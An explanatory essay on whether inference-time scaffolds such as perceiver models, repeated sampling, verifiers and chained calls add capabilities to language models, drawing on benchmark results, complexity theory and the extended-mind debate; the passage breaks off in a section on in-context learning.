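# Whether inference-time scaffolding can add capabilities that a model lacks

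## What is a scaffold, and what does it mean for a model to lack a capability?

A scaffold is software that surrounds a trained AI model while the model is in use. It controls what text the model receives, how often the model runs and what happens to the output. Engineers build scaffolds so that language models, which on their own only turn text into more text, can search the web, edit files or work through a long task. People disagree about whether a scaffold can give a system abilities that the model didn't acquire in training, or only brings out abilities the model already had. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as an ability and whether it belongs to the model or to the whole system.

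A model that reads only text can do no better than guess when a user asks what a pressure gauge in a photograph reads. If it is connected to a second model that reads images, it can send questions about where the needle points and what the units are, and then answer correctly.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Be My Eyes*, built this arrangement from DeepSeek-R1, a large text-only model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model that takes in images. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.1% when it received only the words of each question, since some questions can be answered from their wording alone. When it could converse with the small model for up to five turns, the pair scored 72.7%. DeepSeek-R1 itself was unchanged, and only the system around it was different. It is less obvious whether we can therefore say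 that DeepSeek-R1 "can now answer questions about pictures".

### The model and what surrounds it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary V. At its core is a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary:

p_θ : (x₁, …, xₙ) ↦ z, where z holds |V| numbers

The θ stands for the weights, the numbers learned in training. A further step turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The program adds that token to the list and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete. In ordinary use the weights don't change, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore calls the bare model a "stateless text-completion engine". A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software resends the whole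 conversation each time.

A scaffold can send a model only a limited amount of input per call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, including both input and output. For a text-only model, everything a scaffold contributes has to fit in that window as tokens.

Most scaffolds for longer tasks run some version of an agent loop. With the gauge, one pass would go like this:

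1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool (here, one that forwards questions to the image model) and the user's question.
2. The text model runs on this prompt. Its output is either a final answer or a request in an agreed format, for instance the tool's name followed by "Where does the needle point?"
3. The scaffold recognises the request and carries it out, sending the question and the photograph to the image model. The text model does nothing during this step.
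4. The image model returns a sentence such as "Slightly past 40", and the scaffold appends it to the prompt.
5. The scaffold calls the text model again with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the output contains no request.

Codex sets no hard limit on the number of cycles. OpenAI points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the context window, so the scaffold also has to manage what stays in the window. The loop does not depend on any particular model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that Codex can run with different models behind the same interface. Huang and colleagues use a simpler pattern. The two models alternate turns, and the image model writes the final answer.

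At step 5, the text model receives an ordinary text prompt. *Latent-Lens* (2026), a study of how small language models can work with image models, includes the template for its text-based version, which opens with "A vision model looked at the image and responded:" and then gives the description and the question. The text model receives no other information about the image.

Engineers build scaffolds from a few basic components, which they combine in many ways. Repeated calls let the same model draft, check and retry. Text in the prompt supplies instructions, worked examples or reference material. Tools, such as a code interpreter or search engine, carry out operations and return the results. Helper models do work that the main model does badly or cannot do. A helper that takes in images, sound or other signals and describes them is called a perceiver. Memory, such as a scratchpad or database,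 stores information outside the context window until the scaffold puts it back.

The word "scaffold" has no settled usage. AISafety.info calls "scaffolding" a fuzzy term and traces it to the image of structures put up around a building. Many engineers now write "harness" instead. *Harness Engineering* (2026) dates this usage to early 2026 and defines a harness as everything in an agent except the model. Some authors use "scaffold" for what a program assembles before the model runs and "harness" for the machinery that runs it. But *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that agents keep reassembling that material as they go. The two phases therefore overlap, and little is lost by treating the words as synonyms. The underlying model is the trained model inside the scaffold, with its weights unchanged, and the system is that model together with its scaffold, tools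 and helpers.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts the choice of underlying model as part of the harness. Under this definition, someone could credit a better harness with gains that came from a better model, so a fair test of what scaffolds add has to hold the model fixed.

AISafety.info and BlueDot Impact, which both write introductions to AI safety, exclude fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) from scaffolding. That exclusion covers the underlying model but not its helpers. Huang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their perceiver on 12,145 questions, with example conversations that GPT-4o, a stronger image-reading model, had generated. So a scaffold can bring a good deal of learned ability with it in the weights of its helper models. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) had already separated two routes to a language system that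 handles images: training a model end to end on pictures and text, which changes the language model, or chaining existing vision models to a language model as tools, which does not.

### Three ways for a capability to be absent

When people say a model can't do something, they may mean only that it doesn't do it under ordinary prompting. For example, developers train chat models to refuse requests for hate speech, but jailbreak prompts, which users write to get around that training, can still produce it. A capability that doesn't appear in a model's default behaviour but that some prompt can bring out is called a hidden capability. Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools or light training that bring out the most a model can do.

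A stronger claim is that no prompt and no number of attempts will produce the behaviour within a stated budget. That is a missing capability. The budget belongs in the definition for a mathematical reason. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is one in a thousand. The chance of at least one correct answer is then 1% in ten attempts and 63% in a thousand. An evaluator who stops after ten will probably conclude that the model lacks the capability, while one who makes a thousand attempts will probably find it. A useful definition of lacking a capability therefore has to limit the number of attempts. Without a limit, even a program that picks every token at random would count as having every capability,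 because it has some chance of producing any given text.

A model can also fail because it never receives the input. DeepSeek-R1 has no component that accepts an image, so the photograph never reaches it and more attempts do not help. Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on MathVista without the pictures, and it scored 30.9%, somewhat below DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-4o has a working image input and scored 65.6% when it received the pictures. The two text-only scores are therefore not enough to tell a model that lacks an image input from one whose pictures were withheld.

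A text-only model has no input channel for taking in the photograph as an image, but someone could type out its pixel values as numbers. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, which would fit in a long enough context window. If the model still failed, it would have received the signal but been unable to use it, which is a missing capability in the budgeted sense.

The gauge also exposes a gap in the phrase "no prompt". A prompt that contains an accurate description of the photograph is still a prompt, and with it the text model may well answer correctly. If the description happens to include the reading, almost any model will. A claim that a capability is missing therefore has to say what information the prompt may contain, and who or what may put it there. (How evaluators handle this in practice is a separate problem.)

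### Credit to the model or credit to the system

One way to assign credit is to attribute to the model only what its weights compute and to treat the rest as working conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* takes roughly this view, with the language model doing all the reasoning and the harness handling execution, memory and communication. The other way is to credit the whole system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of memory, tools and harnesses, argues that agency is "not located in the model alone" and arises from how the model and its surroundings work together. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* goes further, claiming that the harness, rather than the model, determines what an agent can perceive.

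These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent is a system and a model is one part of it. Either can have a capability that the other lacks. If a chat service has a perfect filter for hate speech, the system cannot produce any, although the model inside it still can. With the gauge, the system can do more than the model.

The distinction has some bearing on policy. BlueDot Impact notes that many proposals set their thresholds by the computing power used to train a model. Such a threshold applies to the model, but users can add a scaffold later in ways that regulators did not foresee.

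Swapping parts in and out can show more precisely how much each one contributes. Huang and colleagues report enough combinations to try this on two tests, MathVista and MathVision. MathVision is built from competition mathematics problems with pictures.

| Configuration (accuracy, %) | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, words only | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, with images | 67.7 | 26.8 |
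| DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as perceiver | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o as text-only model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as perceiver | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with InternVL3-8B as perceiver | 73.1 | 50.6 |

On MathVista, the perceiver contributes most of the performance. Alone it scores within five points of the pair, and removing it lowers the score by 35.6 points. On MathVision, DeepSeek-R1 without any pictures outscores the perceiver with them. Removing the perceiver there lowers the score by only 5.9 points, while replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o lowers it by 15.7. Which model contributes more therefore depends on the test. Swapping one perceiver for another changes the scores very little, but the two are about equally strong, so this doesn't show how the pair would perform with a weak one.

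### Ability as a conditional

Numbers of this kind don't settle what it means for a model to have a capability. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin answer that question with what they call the conditional analysis of model abilities. They start from what they take to be the standard view among practitioners, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. They object that success can be a coincidence. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition.

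They therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output on questions of that type is reliably a success whenever the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for that explanation, without making any claim about minds. They also propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will give a new answer, whereas the model with the standing instruction will still output 57. If "+" becomes "plus", an adding model's answer should stay the same.

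The analysis explains hidden capabilities well. Training a model to refuse makes it try less often, but it mostly remains true that the model succeeds when it tries.

Harding and Sharadin's test suggests that DeepSeek-R1 cannot read gauges from photographs, even when a scaffold includes a perceiver that describes them. Their definition might seem to imply that it can, because they identify the model with the function p_θ, count the scaffolding as background conditions, and ask only for *some* set of such conditions. But if the photograph stays the same and the perceiver's report changes from 40 to 60, the text model has only the new report to reason from. If the photograph changes in a way that the perceiver misses, the text model has no reason to answer differently. The best explanation of its output is that it is directed at reasoning from a description, a useful ability that DeepSeek-R1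 had before anyone attached a perceiver.

Harding and Sharadin also guard against rigged conditions, in which a model succeeds by repeating what the prompt has told it. That would be the case here if the perceiver wrote "the gauge reads 42 psi", because the text model could copy the answer. The text model would have to work out the reading if the perceiver instead gave the needle's position and the marks on the scale.

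The two philosophers' view also allows for the other verdict, though. They regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, so whatever evaluators hold fixed across every test can reasonably count as part of the model, and a sufficiently complex scaffold may amount to a new model. If a company sold DeepSeek-R1 only with a perceiver attached, and evaluators tested it only in that form, then on this account "the model" could read gauges.

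### The extended mind and the pencil

Philosophers argued about a similar boundary in people long before language models existed. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) ask where the mind stops and the world begins. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers propose a parity rule, under which a process outside the head is part of a person's cognition if everyone would call it cognitive were it done inside the head.

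In Clark and Chalmers's best-known case, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. Inga remembers the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook plays the same part for him that memory plays for Inga. They find the case convincing because he consults the notebook constantly, can easily access its contents, automatically endorses what he finds, and endorsed it when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that the last feature is necessary.

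This reasoning about parts and wholes can be applied to DeepSeek-R1 without crediting it with a mind. Parity supports saying that the combined system can read pictures. Few people would hesitate to say this of a single network with a component that turned pictures into descriptions, and it seems arbitrary to deny it because the component is in a separate network. The conditions of reliance are harder to apply. A perceiver that a product consults for every image is constantly available, but one that a researcher attaches for an afternoon is available only temporarily. It is also doubtful that the text model automatically endorses the perceiver's reports, because Huang and colleagues instruct it to ask for clarification when a report leaves something out. This resembles consulting another person, which Clark and Chalmers do allow as an extension of the mind where trust and reliance are high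 enough.

"The Extended Mind" also considers the objection that the real mind is the portable package of resources a person always carries. It grants the objection some force but answers that the important thing is reliable coupling. For language models, the portable package is the weights, and it is of interest because the same weights may run inside thousands of different scaffolds.

The standard objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They caricature Clark's view as implying that a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to infer that X is part of Y because X interacts closely with Y. Nerve cells, for example, drive muscles without being parts of them. They argue that deciding whether something belongs to a cognitive process requires looking at what goes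 on inside it, and that this requires a "mark of the cognitive". As that mark, they propose that cognitive states involve content that does not derive from social convention, unlike the meaning of a stop sign.

The objection seems right against the claim that DeepSeek-R1 itself gained sight, because a close connection to a perceiver does not turn the text model's processing into visual processing. The objection is weaker against the claim that the *pair* can read pictures than it was against the notebook. Adams and Aizawa rely on the difference between what brains do and what pencils or DVD players do, but the perceiver is a neural network much like DeepSeek-R1. Their proposed mark does not help much either, because people disagree about whether language models have any underived content.

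In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, the critic of Clark) and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. They argue that cognition is spread across a coupled system only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it means. That standard is demanding, and it is hard to see what would show that two models exchanging five messages had met it.

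A more modest distinction explains most of the photograph example. In *F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, a review of the critics' book, Shapiro (2009) singles out the difference between claiming that a cognitive *system* extends beyond the head and claiming that cognitive *processing* does. A system can include a part that does a different kind of work from the rest. DeepSeek-R1 and its perceiver can form a system that answers questions about pictures even though only the perceiver processes pixels. If the system misreads the gauge because the perceiver misplaced the needle, training DeepSeek-R1 further in arithmetic is unlikely to fix the error.

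## Can many calls to the same model produce what one call cannot?

A scaffold can run a model many times on the same question and keep one of the answers, or it can chain the calls by putting the output of one into the prompt of the next. Repeated attempts make success more likely only if each attempt has some chance of succeeding, even a small one. Chained calls can carry out longer computations than a single call can, though it matters how much of the computation somebody wrote into the scaffold beforehand.

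### Repeated attempts

The formula from the previous section, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, holds because k independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If p = 0.01, the chance of at least one correct answer is 9.6% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred and 99.3% in five hundred. If p = 0, pass@k is zero for any number of attempts.

In practice, p is rarely exactly zero, since random sampling gives almost every text some chance of appearing. Repeated calls are therefore useful when p is large enough to make a success likely in the number of attempts someone can run.

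Researchers usually average pass@k over a whole benchmark and call the result coverage, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. To estimate it, they generate N attempts at each problem, count the C correct ones and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. Using every selection gives a steadier estimate than using only the first k attempts.

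In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Their tests included MATH (mathematics word problems), CodeContests (competitive programming problems) and SWE-bench Lite (fixing reported faults in real software).

| Model and test | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
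| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models on CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43%, so a weaker model overtook it through repeated attempts alone. The Pythia models never wrote a correct program for CodeContests. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. For any one problem, 10,000 failures rule out a success rate above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out a rate of one in a million. In the previous section's terms, Pythia lacks the capability for competitive programming within a limit of 10,000 attempts.

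The MATH row needs some caution because Brown and colleagues graded only the final answer. In MATH this is often a short number, and a very small model with 10,000 attempts can probably get many of these answers right by luck. The researchers did read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers and found more than 90% of them sound, but those came from a much stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on primary-school arithmetic problems.

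Later work has mostly studied the problems that stay unsolved. For a single problem, each further attempt cuts the remaining chance of failure by a constant factor, but across a whole benchmark the failure rate falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this difference to the spread of difficulty. The easier problems are solved early, and further progress depends on a long tail of problems with a very small p. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that this spread always keeps coverage below what the average p would suggest. For example, if one problem has p = 0.02 and another has p = 0, the average is 0.01, and the formula predicts 63% coverage after a hundred attempts. The actual coverage is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%.

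Predicting coverage at large k from a few attempts is therefore risky. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem reveal only the benchmark averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Coverage at a larger k also depends on higher powers, so even unlimited problems would not determine it without an assumption about the hardest ones. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts coverage at 10,000 attempts from dozens or hundreds, but its experiments could not measure success rates below 1 in 10,000, so they could not distinguish very hard problems from impossible ones.

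Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics, tested this tail directly. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes ten randomly drawn problems that GPT-5 had failed to solve in any of 32 runs. Another 100 runs on each problem produced no correct answer. A hundred failures on one problem exclude only success rates above about 3%, but the thousand failures together put the average for the ten below about 0.3%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* does report a gain on the benchmark's hardest tier, where GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs and eight in the two combined. The runs used different software, however, so repetition alone may not explain the gain.

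Training can raise p on some problems while lowering it on others. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that training a model to reason often raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, while coverage at 256 attempts drops from nearly 100% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve up to 256 attempts for this reason. Many calls to an earlier version of a model may therefore solve problems that the later version cannot.

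### Finding the correct attempt

Coverage at a very large k is a weak indicator of usefulness. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, coverage approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts then scores the same as one that succeeds half the time. To benefit from rare successes, a system also needs a verifier to pick out the correct answers.

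When Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on MATH, its coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem without the answer key, using the most common answer, the answer scored highest by a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), or a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote cannot find a rare correct answer. If 1% of attempts give the right answer and 30% agree on a particular wrong one, more sampling makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

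Some fields have verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, comes with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Most software has only tests, which a faulty program can pass. Suppose an attempt is correct and passes with probability c, and is wrong but still passes with probability f. If the scaffold samples until something passes, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

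c / (c + f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so further sampling will not raise the fraction of accepted answers that are correct. With c = 0.01 and f = 0.02, that fraction is one in three, which is far better than 1%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For some, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these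 models could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

More attempts can even make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty program the verifier accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computing was free. Programs for the easy tasks pass within a few attempts, and the hard tasks that remain yield a higher share of false positives. The exact numbers depend on simple tasks, older models and an invented penalty, but any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what more attempts can achieve.

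A verifier also adds information to the system. In most measurements of coverage it has the answer key, which may contain information the model lacks, but nobody has such a key for an unsolved question.

### A model that checks its own work

Without tests or a proof checker, a scaffold can ask the model to review its own answers. This can help even though nothing new comes in from outside. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability p, approves a correct answer with probability a and approves a wrong one with probability b. Among the approved answers, the share that is correct is

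pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time and, when reviewing its answers, approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 56% of the approved answers are right. If the model approved right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would stay at 30%. Self-review therefore depends on an ability to recognise mistakes. A model may have this ability without using it when it writes a first answer, in which case the scaffold brings out a capability the model already had.

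Some evidence suggests that many calls to the same model can produce what one call cannot, though using far more tokens. QED-Nano is a model with 4 billion weights that its developers trained to write proofs for olympiad problems. At test time they added a scaffold in which the same model writes a pool of proofs, repeatedly merges random groups of them into new ones, and finally compares the remaining proofs in pairs. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) reports that the scaffold raised the developers' score on a set of olympiad proofs from 40.0% to 56.9% and used about 22 times as many tokens. When Gai and colleagues tried smaller versions of the scaffold on 300 problems, five to seven calls gave no clear gain over a single call, but 40 calls gave a clear one. They ran each problem only once, and they chose problems of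 medium difficulty, for which there are usually some correct proofs to merge.

Repeated review can also fail. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which some calls to a model write mathematical arguments and others review them. When the writing model cannot fix a flaw, its revisions occasionally produce an argument that is still wrong but whose error the reviewers no longer detect. In the formula above, b rises from round to round, because rejection removes only the errors that the reviewers can detect. In other cases the writers and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse as the exchange goes on. Zheng and colleagues call the first failure relatively rare, but both failures suggest that a model's judgement of its own work becomes less reliable the more a scaffold relies on it.

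### A search built from single lookups

Merging and reviewing already go beyond independent attempts, because later calls build on what earlier ones produced. Gai and colleagues prove that chained calls can, in principle, solve a problem that no single call to the model can. Their example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a network of points joined by one-way links contains a route from a point s to a point t.

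Imagine a railway with one-way lines from A to B, from B to C and from C to D. A scaffold wants to know whether a passenger can get from A to D, and its model can do only one thing, which is to look up whether a direct line joins two given stations. The scaffold runs a standard procedure called breadth-first search:

1. It starts a list of visited stations that contains only A.
2. It queries the model about a line from A to each unvisited station. Only B gets a yes, so B goes on the list.
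3. It does the same from B, which adds C, and then from C, which adds D.
4. It stops when a round adds no new station. The answer is yes if D is on the list.

For N stations, the search needs at most N² lookups and a few lists of N entries. The model never sees a route.

To show that a single call cannot do the same, Gai and colleagues classify problems by the circuits needed to solve them. A circuit here is a network of simple gates arranged in layers. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³), but not exponentially (like 2ⁿ).

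- AC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using gates for "and", "or" and "not" that can each read any number of signals. Looking up one entry in a table is in AC⁰.
- TC⁰ allows gates that also switch on when enough of their inputs are on, so these circuits can count and take majority votes.
- NL is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a machine can confirm a "yes" by lucky guessing, with only enough memory to keep track of a few positions in the input. Reachability is in NL, because the machine can guess the next station at each step and remember only where it is and how many steps it has taken.

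A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about the precision of its arithmetic, a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce whatever it computes in one pass. Reachability is one of the hardest problems in NL, in the sense that AC⁰ circuits can translate every other NL problem into it. Therefore, if a transformer could decide reachability for every network in one pass, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't, though nobody has proved this.

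The result still holds if the model can write a short chain of thought (intermediate working) before its answer, where "short" means that the chain's length grows like the logarithm of the input's length. For example, a table of all possible lines between 1,000 stations has a million entries, so the chain could be about 20 symbols long. With a two-letter alphabet, there are about a million possible chains of that length. A circuit can check them all in parallel with only two extra layers, so the model remains within TC⁰.

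The theorem gives a definite example of a system that can do what its model cannot. But the model contributes very little, since a few lines of code that read the table directly could replace it at every step. The ability to find routes came from the person who wrote the breadth-first search into the scaffold. The theorem is also about what happens as networks grow, so it does not rule out that a sufficiently large transformer handles every network of, say, 50 stations in one pass.

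A long enough chain of thought also removes the limit, because the model can then write out the search itself. The network runs again for every token, so a long answer already amounts to many chained calls in the simplest possible scaffold. The chains in the theorem are tiny by current standards. Gai and colleagues, for example, allowed QED-Nano 65,536 tokens per call. The benefit seems to come from steps that build on each other. Gai and colleagues cite a related result by Mirtaheri and colleagues showing that, if a standard conjecture holds, one long chain can solve a connectivity problem on which a majority vote over many short chains fails.

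### Training the scaffold into the model

If a scaffold only brought out what a model could already do in one pass, training the model on records of the scaffold should make the scaffold unnecessary. Gai and colleagues tried this by recording every call and answer from a model in a scaffold, then training a second model of the same size to write out the whole record by itself.

The first experiments used tiny transformers of about 680,000 weights on two tasks. In Dyck, the model has to write 64 brackets of four kinds so that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. The scaffolds either went back a step when a verifier gave a poor score or ran A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The same-size students never matched the scaffolded models. Those that learned from the records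 alone did worse than the original model without a scaffold, and those that started from the original model stayed at about its level. Training on twenty times as many records made almost no difference.

Larger students did better. On Sokoban with backtracking, the largest overtook the scaffolded model. With A* search, larger students narrowed the gap with the scaffolded model from 65 percentage points to 13, but none closed it. Writing out more of the calculation also helped. In a test on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, Gai and colleagues trained models to write out different numbers of steps, starting from the first. Models that learned to write 19 or 20 steps matched the scaffold, while those that wrote far fewer fell well behind.

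The scaffolds in these small experiments had a good deal of help from outside the model. In the arithmetic test, a verifier compared each proposed step with the true solution. In Sokoban, A* search finds a shortest solution without any model, and the model's advice only made the records about 36% shorter. A student that fails to reproduce such a scaffold has failed to learn a search algorithm, which is different from failing to learn what the original model could do.

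The test on competition mathematics is closer to ordinary use because its scaffold contains no verifier and no algorithm for the problems. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, writes several solutions independently. It then reads them in groups and writes a new solution from each group, repeating this until one solution is left. The largest version makes 64 first attempts and merges them in rounds of 16, four and one calls, for a total of 85 calls. It reached 43.6% on a test where a single call scored about 31%. A student model of the same size, trained on records of the scaffold's runs, levelled off near 36%, so training transferred some of the gain. A student with 4 billion weights closed the remaining gap to the scaffold.

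Gai and colleagues conclude that the small student lacks the capacity to represent what the scaffold computes. The mathematics experiment is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. A model with 4 billion weights probably already knows more mathematics, so its success may be due as much to knowledge as to capacity. Gai and colleagues also ran Qwen3-1.7B with its "thinking" mode switched off, which prevented the long working that had removed the gap in the arithmetic test. The theorem doesn't apply directly either, because its chains are far shorter than a written solution to a competition problem.

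### Who writes the program?

A scaffold with memory can go further in theory than any fixed search. A language model that reads a limited window of text and always picks the likeliest token can only be in a finite number of states, which restricts what it can compute. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory it could read and write, without changing the model's weights. He showed that the combination can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

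The model again does little of the work. The machine Schuurmans chose has 15 internal states and two symbols, so it has at most 30 rules of the form "in this state, on reading this symbol, write that one and move". His prompts state the rules, the model applies one at a time, and the memory holds everything else. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later removed the external memory. If a model can keep writing forever and its output is fed back as input, the growing text can serve as the memory.

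Schuurmans wrote the prompts, and somebody would still have to write the program for each task. Universality means that for every algorithm there is some program that makes the system carry it out, but the model may not be able to find that program. A laptop's processor is also universal, apart from its finite memory, and it cannot prove theorems until someone installs theorem-proving software.

This gives a way to judge the other scaffolds. Breadth-first search is a complete method for solving every reachability problem before the model makes its first lookup. A routine that prompts the model to write several solutions and then merge them contains nothing about how to solve any particular problem, so the mathematics has to come from the model. If a model writes a search program and the scaffold only runs it, the algorithm came from the model's training, even though the model could not have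 carried it out unaided.

### Research mathematics

The AI co-mathematician is mostly a general routine of this sort. A coordinating agent, a model running in its own loop, divides a project into several lines of work. Other agents search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. A report is finished only when every reviewing agent has approved it. All the agents run on standard Gemini models without special training.

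Marc Lackenby, a mathematician, used it on an open problem in group theory from the *Kourovka Notebook*, a long-running collection of such problems. One line of work tried to disprove the conjecture without success. A reviewing agent then noticed a method that might prove the conjecture instead, and the coordinating agent switched to it. A reviewing agent found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the criticism, saw how to fill the gap and told the system, which wrote out a complete proof. The chained calls had produced a strategy that he called "really, really clever" and found the gap in it, but Lackenby supplied the missing step.

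To measure what the system can do without human help, Epoch AI ran it on the 48 non-public problems of FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers never saw them. The system solved 23, or 48%, which was the highest score on that tier when Zheng and colleagues published it in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly runs on, had scored 19% in Epoch AI's standard scaffold. Three of the 23 problems had not been solved by any system before, but the system failed on two that other systems had solved.

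The 29-point difference between the scores reflects the combined effect of chaining and several other advantages. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens, whereas Epoch AI's standard scaffold caps them. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, which outperforms Gemini 3.1 Pro alone on Google's internal problems. It had tools for searching the literature and developing larger programs, and it succeeded on one internal problem by translating a question about tilings into a form an existing logic solver could handle. Chaining did help on at least one other internal problem, where reviewers caught logical errors much like those the single models had made, and the system corrected them before answering.

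Zheng and colleagues don't report how Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored if it had used the same number of tokens on independent attempts. If its coverage with that many tokens were also around 48%, the co-mathematician's advantage would come mainly from picking out correct answers that the model already produces occasionally. If coverage were much lower, the chained calls and tools would have produced solutions that sampling alone does not.

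## Can text placed in the prompt teach a model something it never learned?

A scaffold can put a manual, worked examples, instructions or notes from earlier work into a model's prompt. Models often adapt to such material without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

How much text in the prompt can add depends on what the model lacks. Suppose a model has to decide whether a pump is safe to run at a certain pressure. If it lacks a fact, such as the pump's maximum pressure, one line from the manual supplies it. If it lacks a procedure, such as the manufacturer's sequence of checks before a restart, a written list supplies that too, provided the model can carry out each step. If it lacks a skill, such as reading a table with two sets of headings, describing the skill doesn't guarantee that the model can perform it.

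### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a predictor that has met many tasks and has to work out from the prompt which one it now faces. A task, written τ, is any source of text with its own statistics, such as weather reports or chess notation. Training a network to predict the next token across many tasks pushes it towards the best possible predictor for someone who knows the mix of tasks but not the current one:

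P(next token | text) = Σ_τ P(next token | text, τ) · P(τ | text)

P(τ | text) ∝ P(text | τ) · P(τ)

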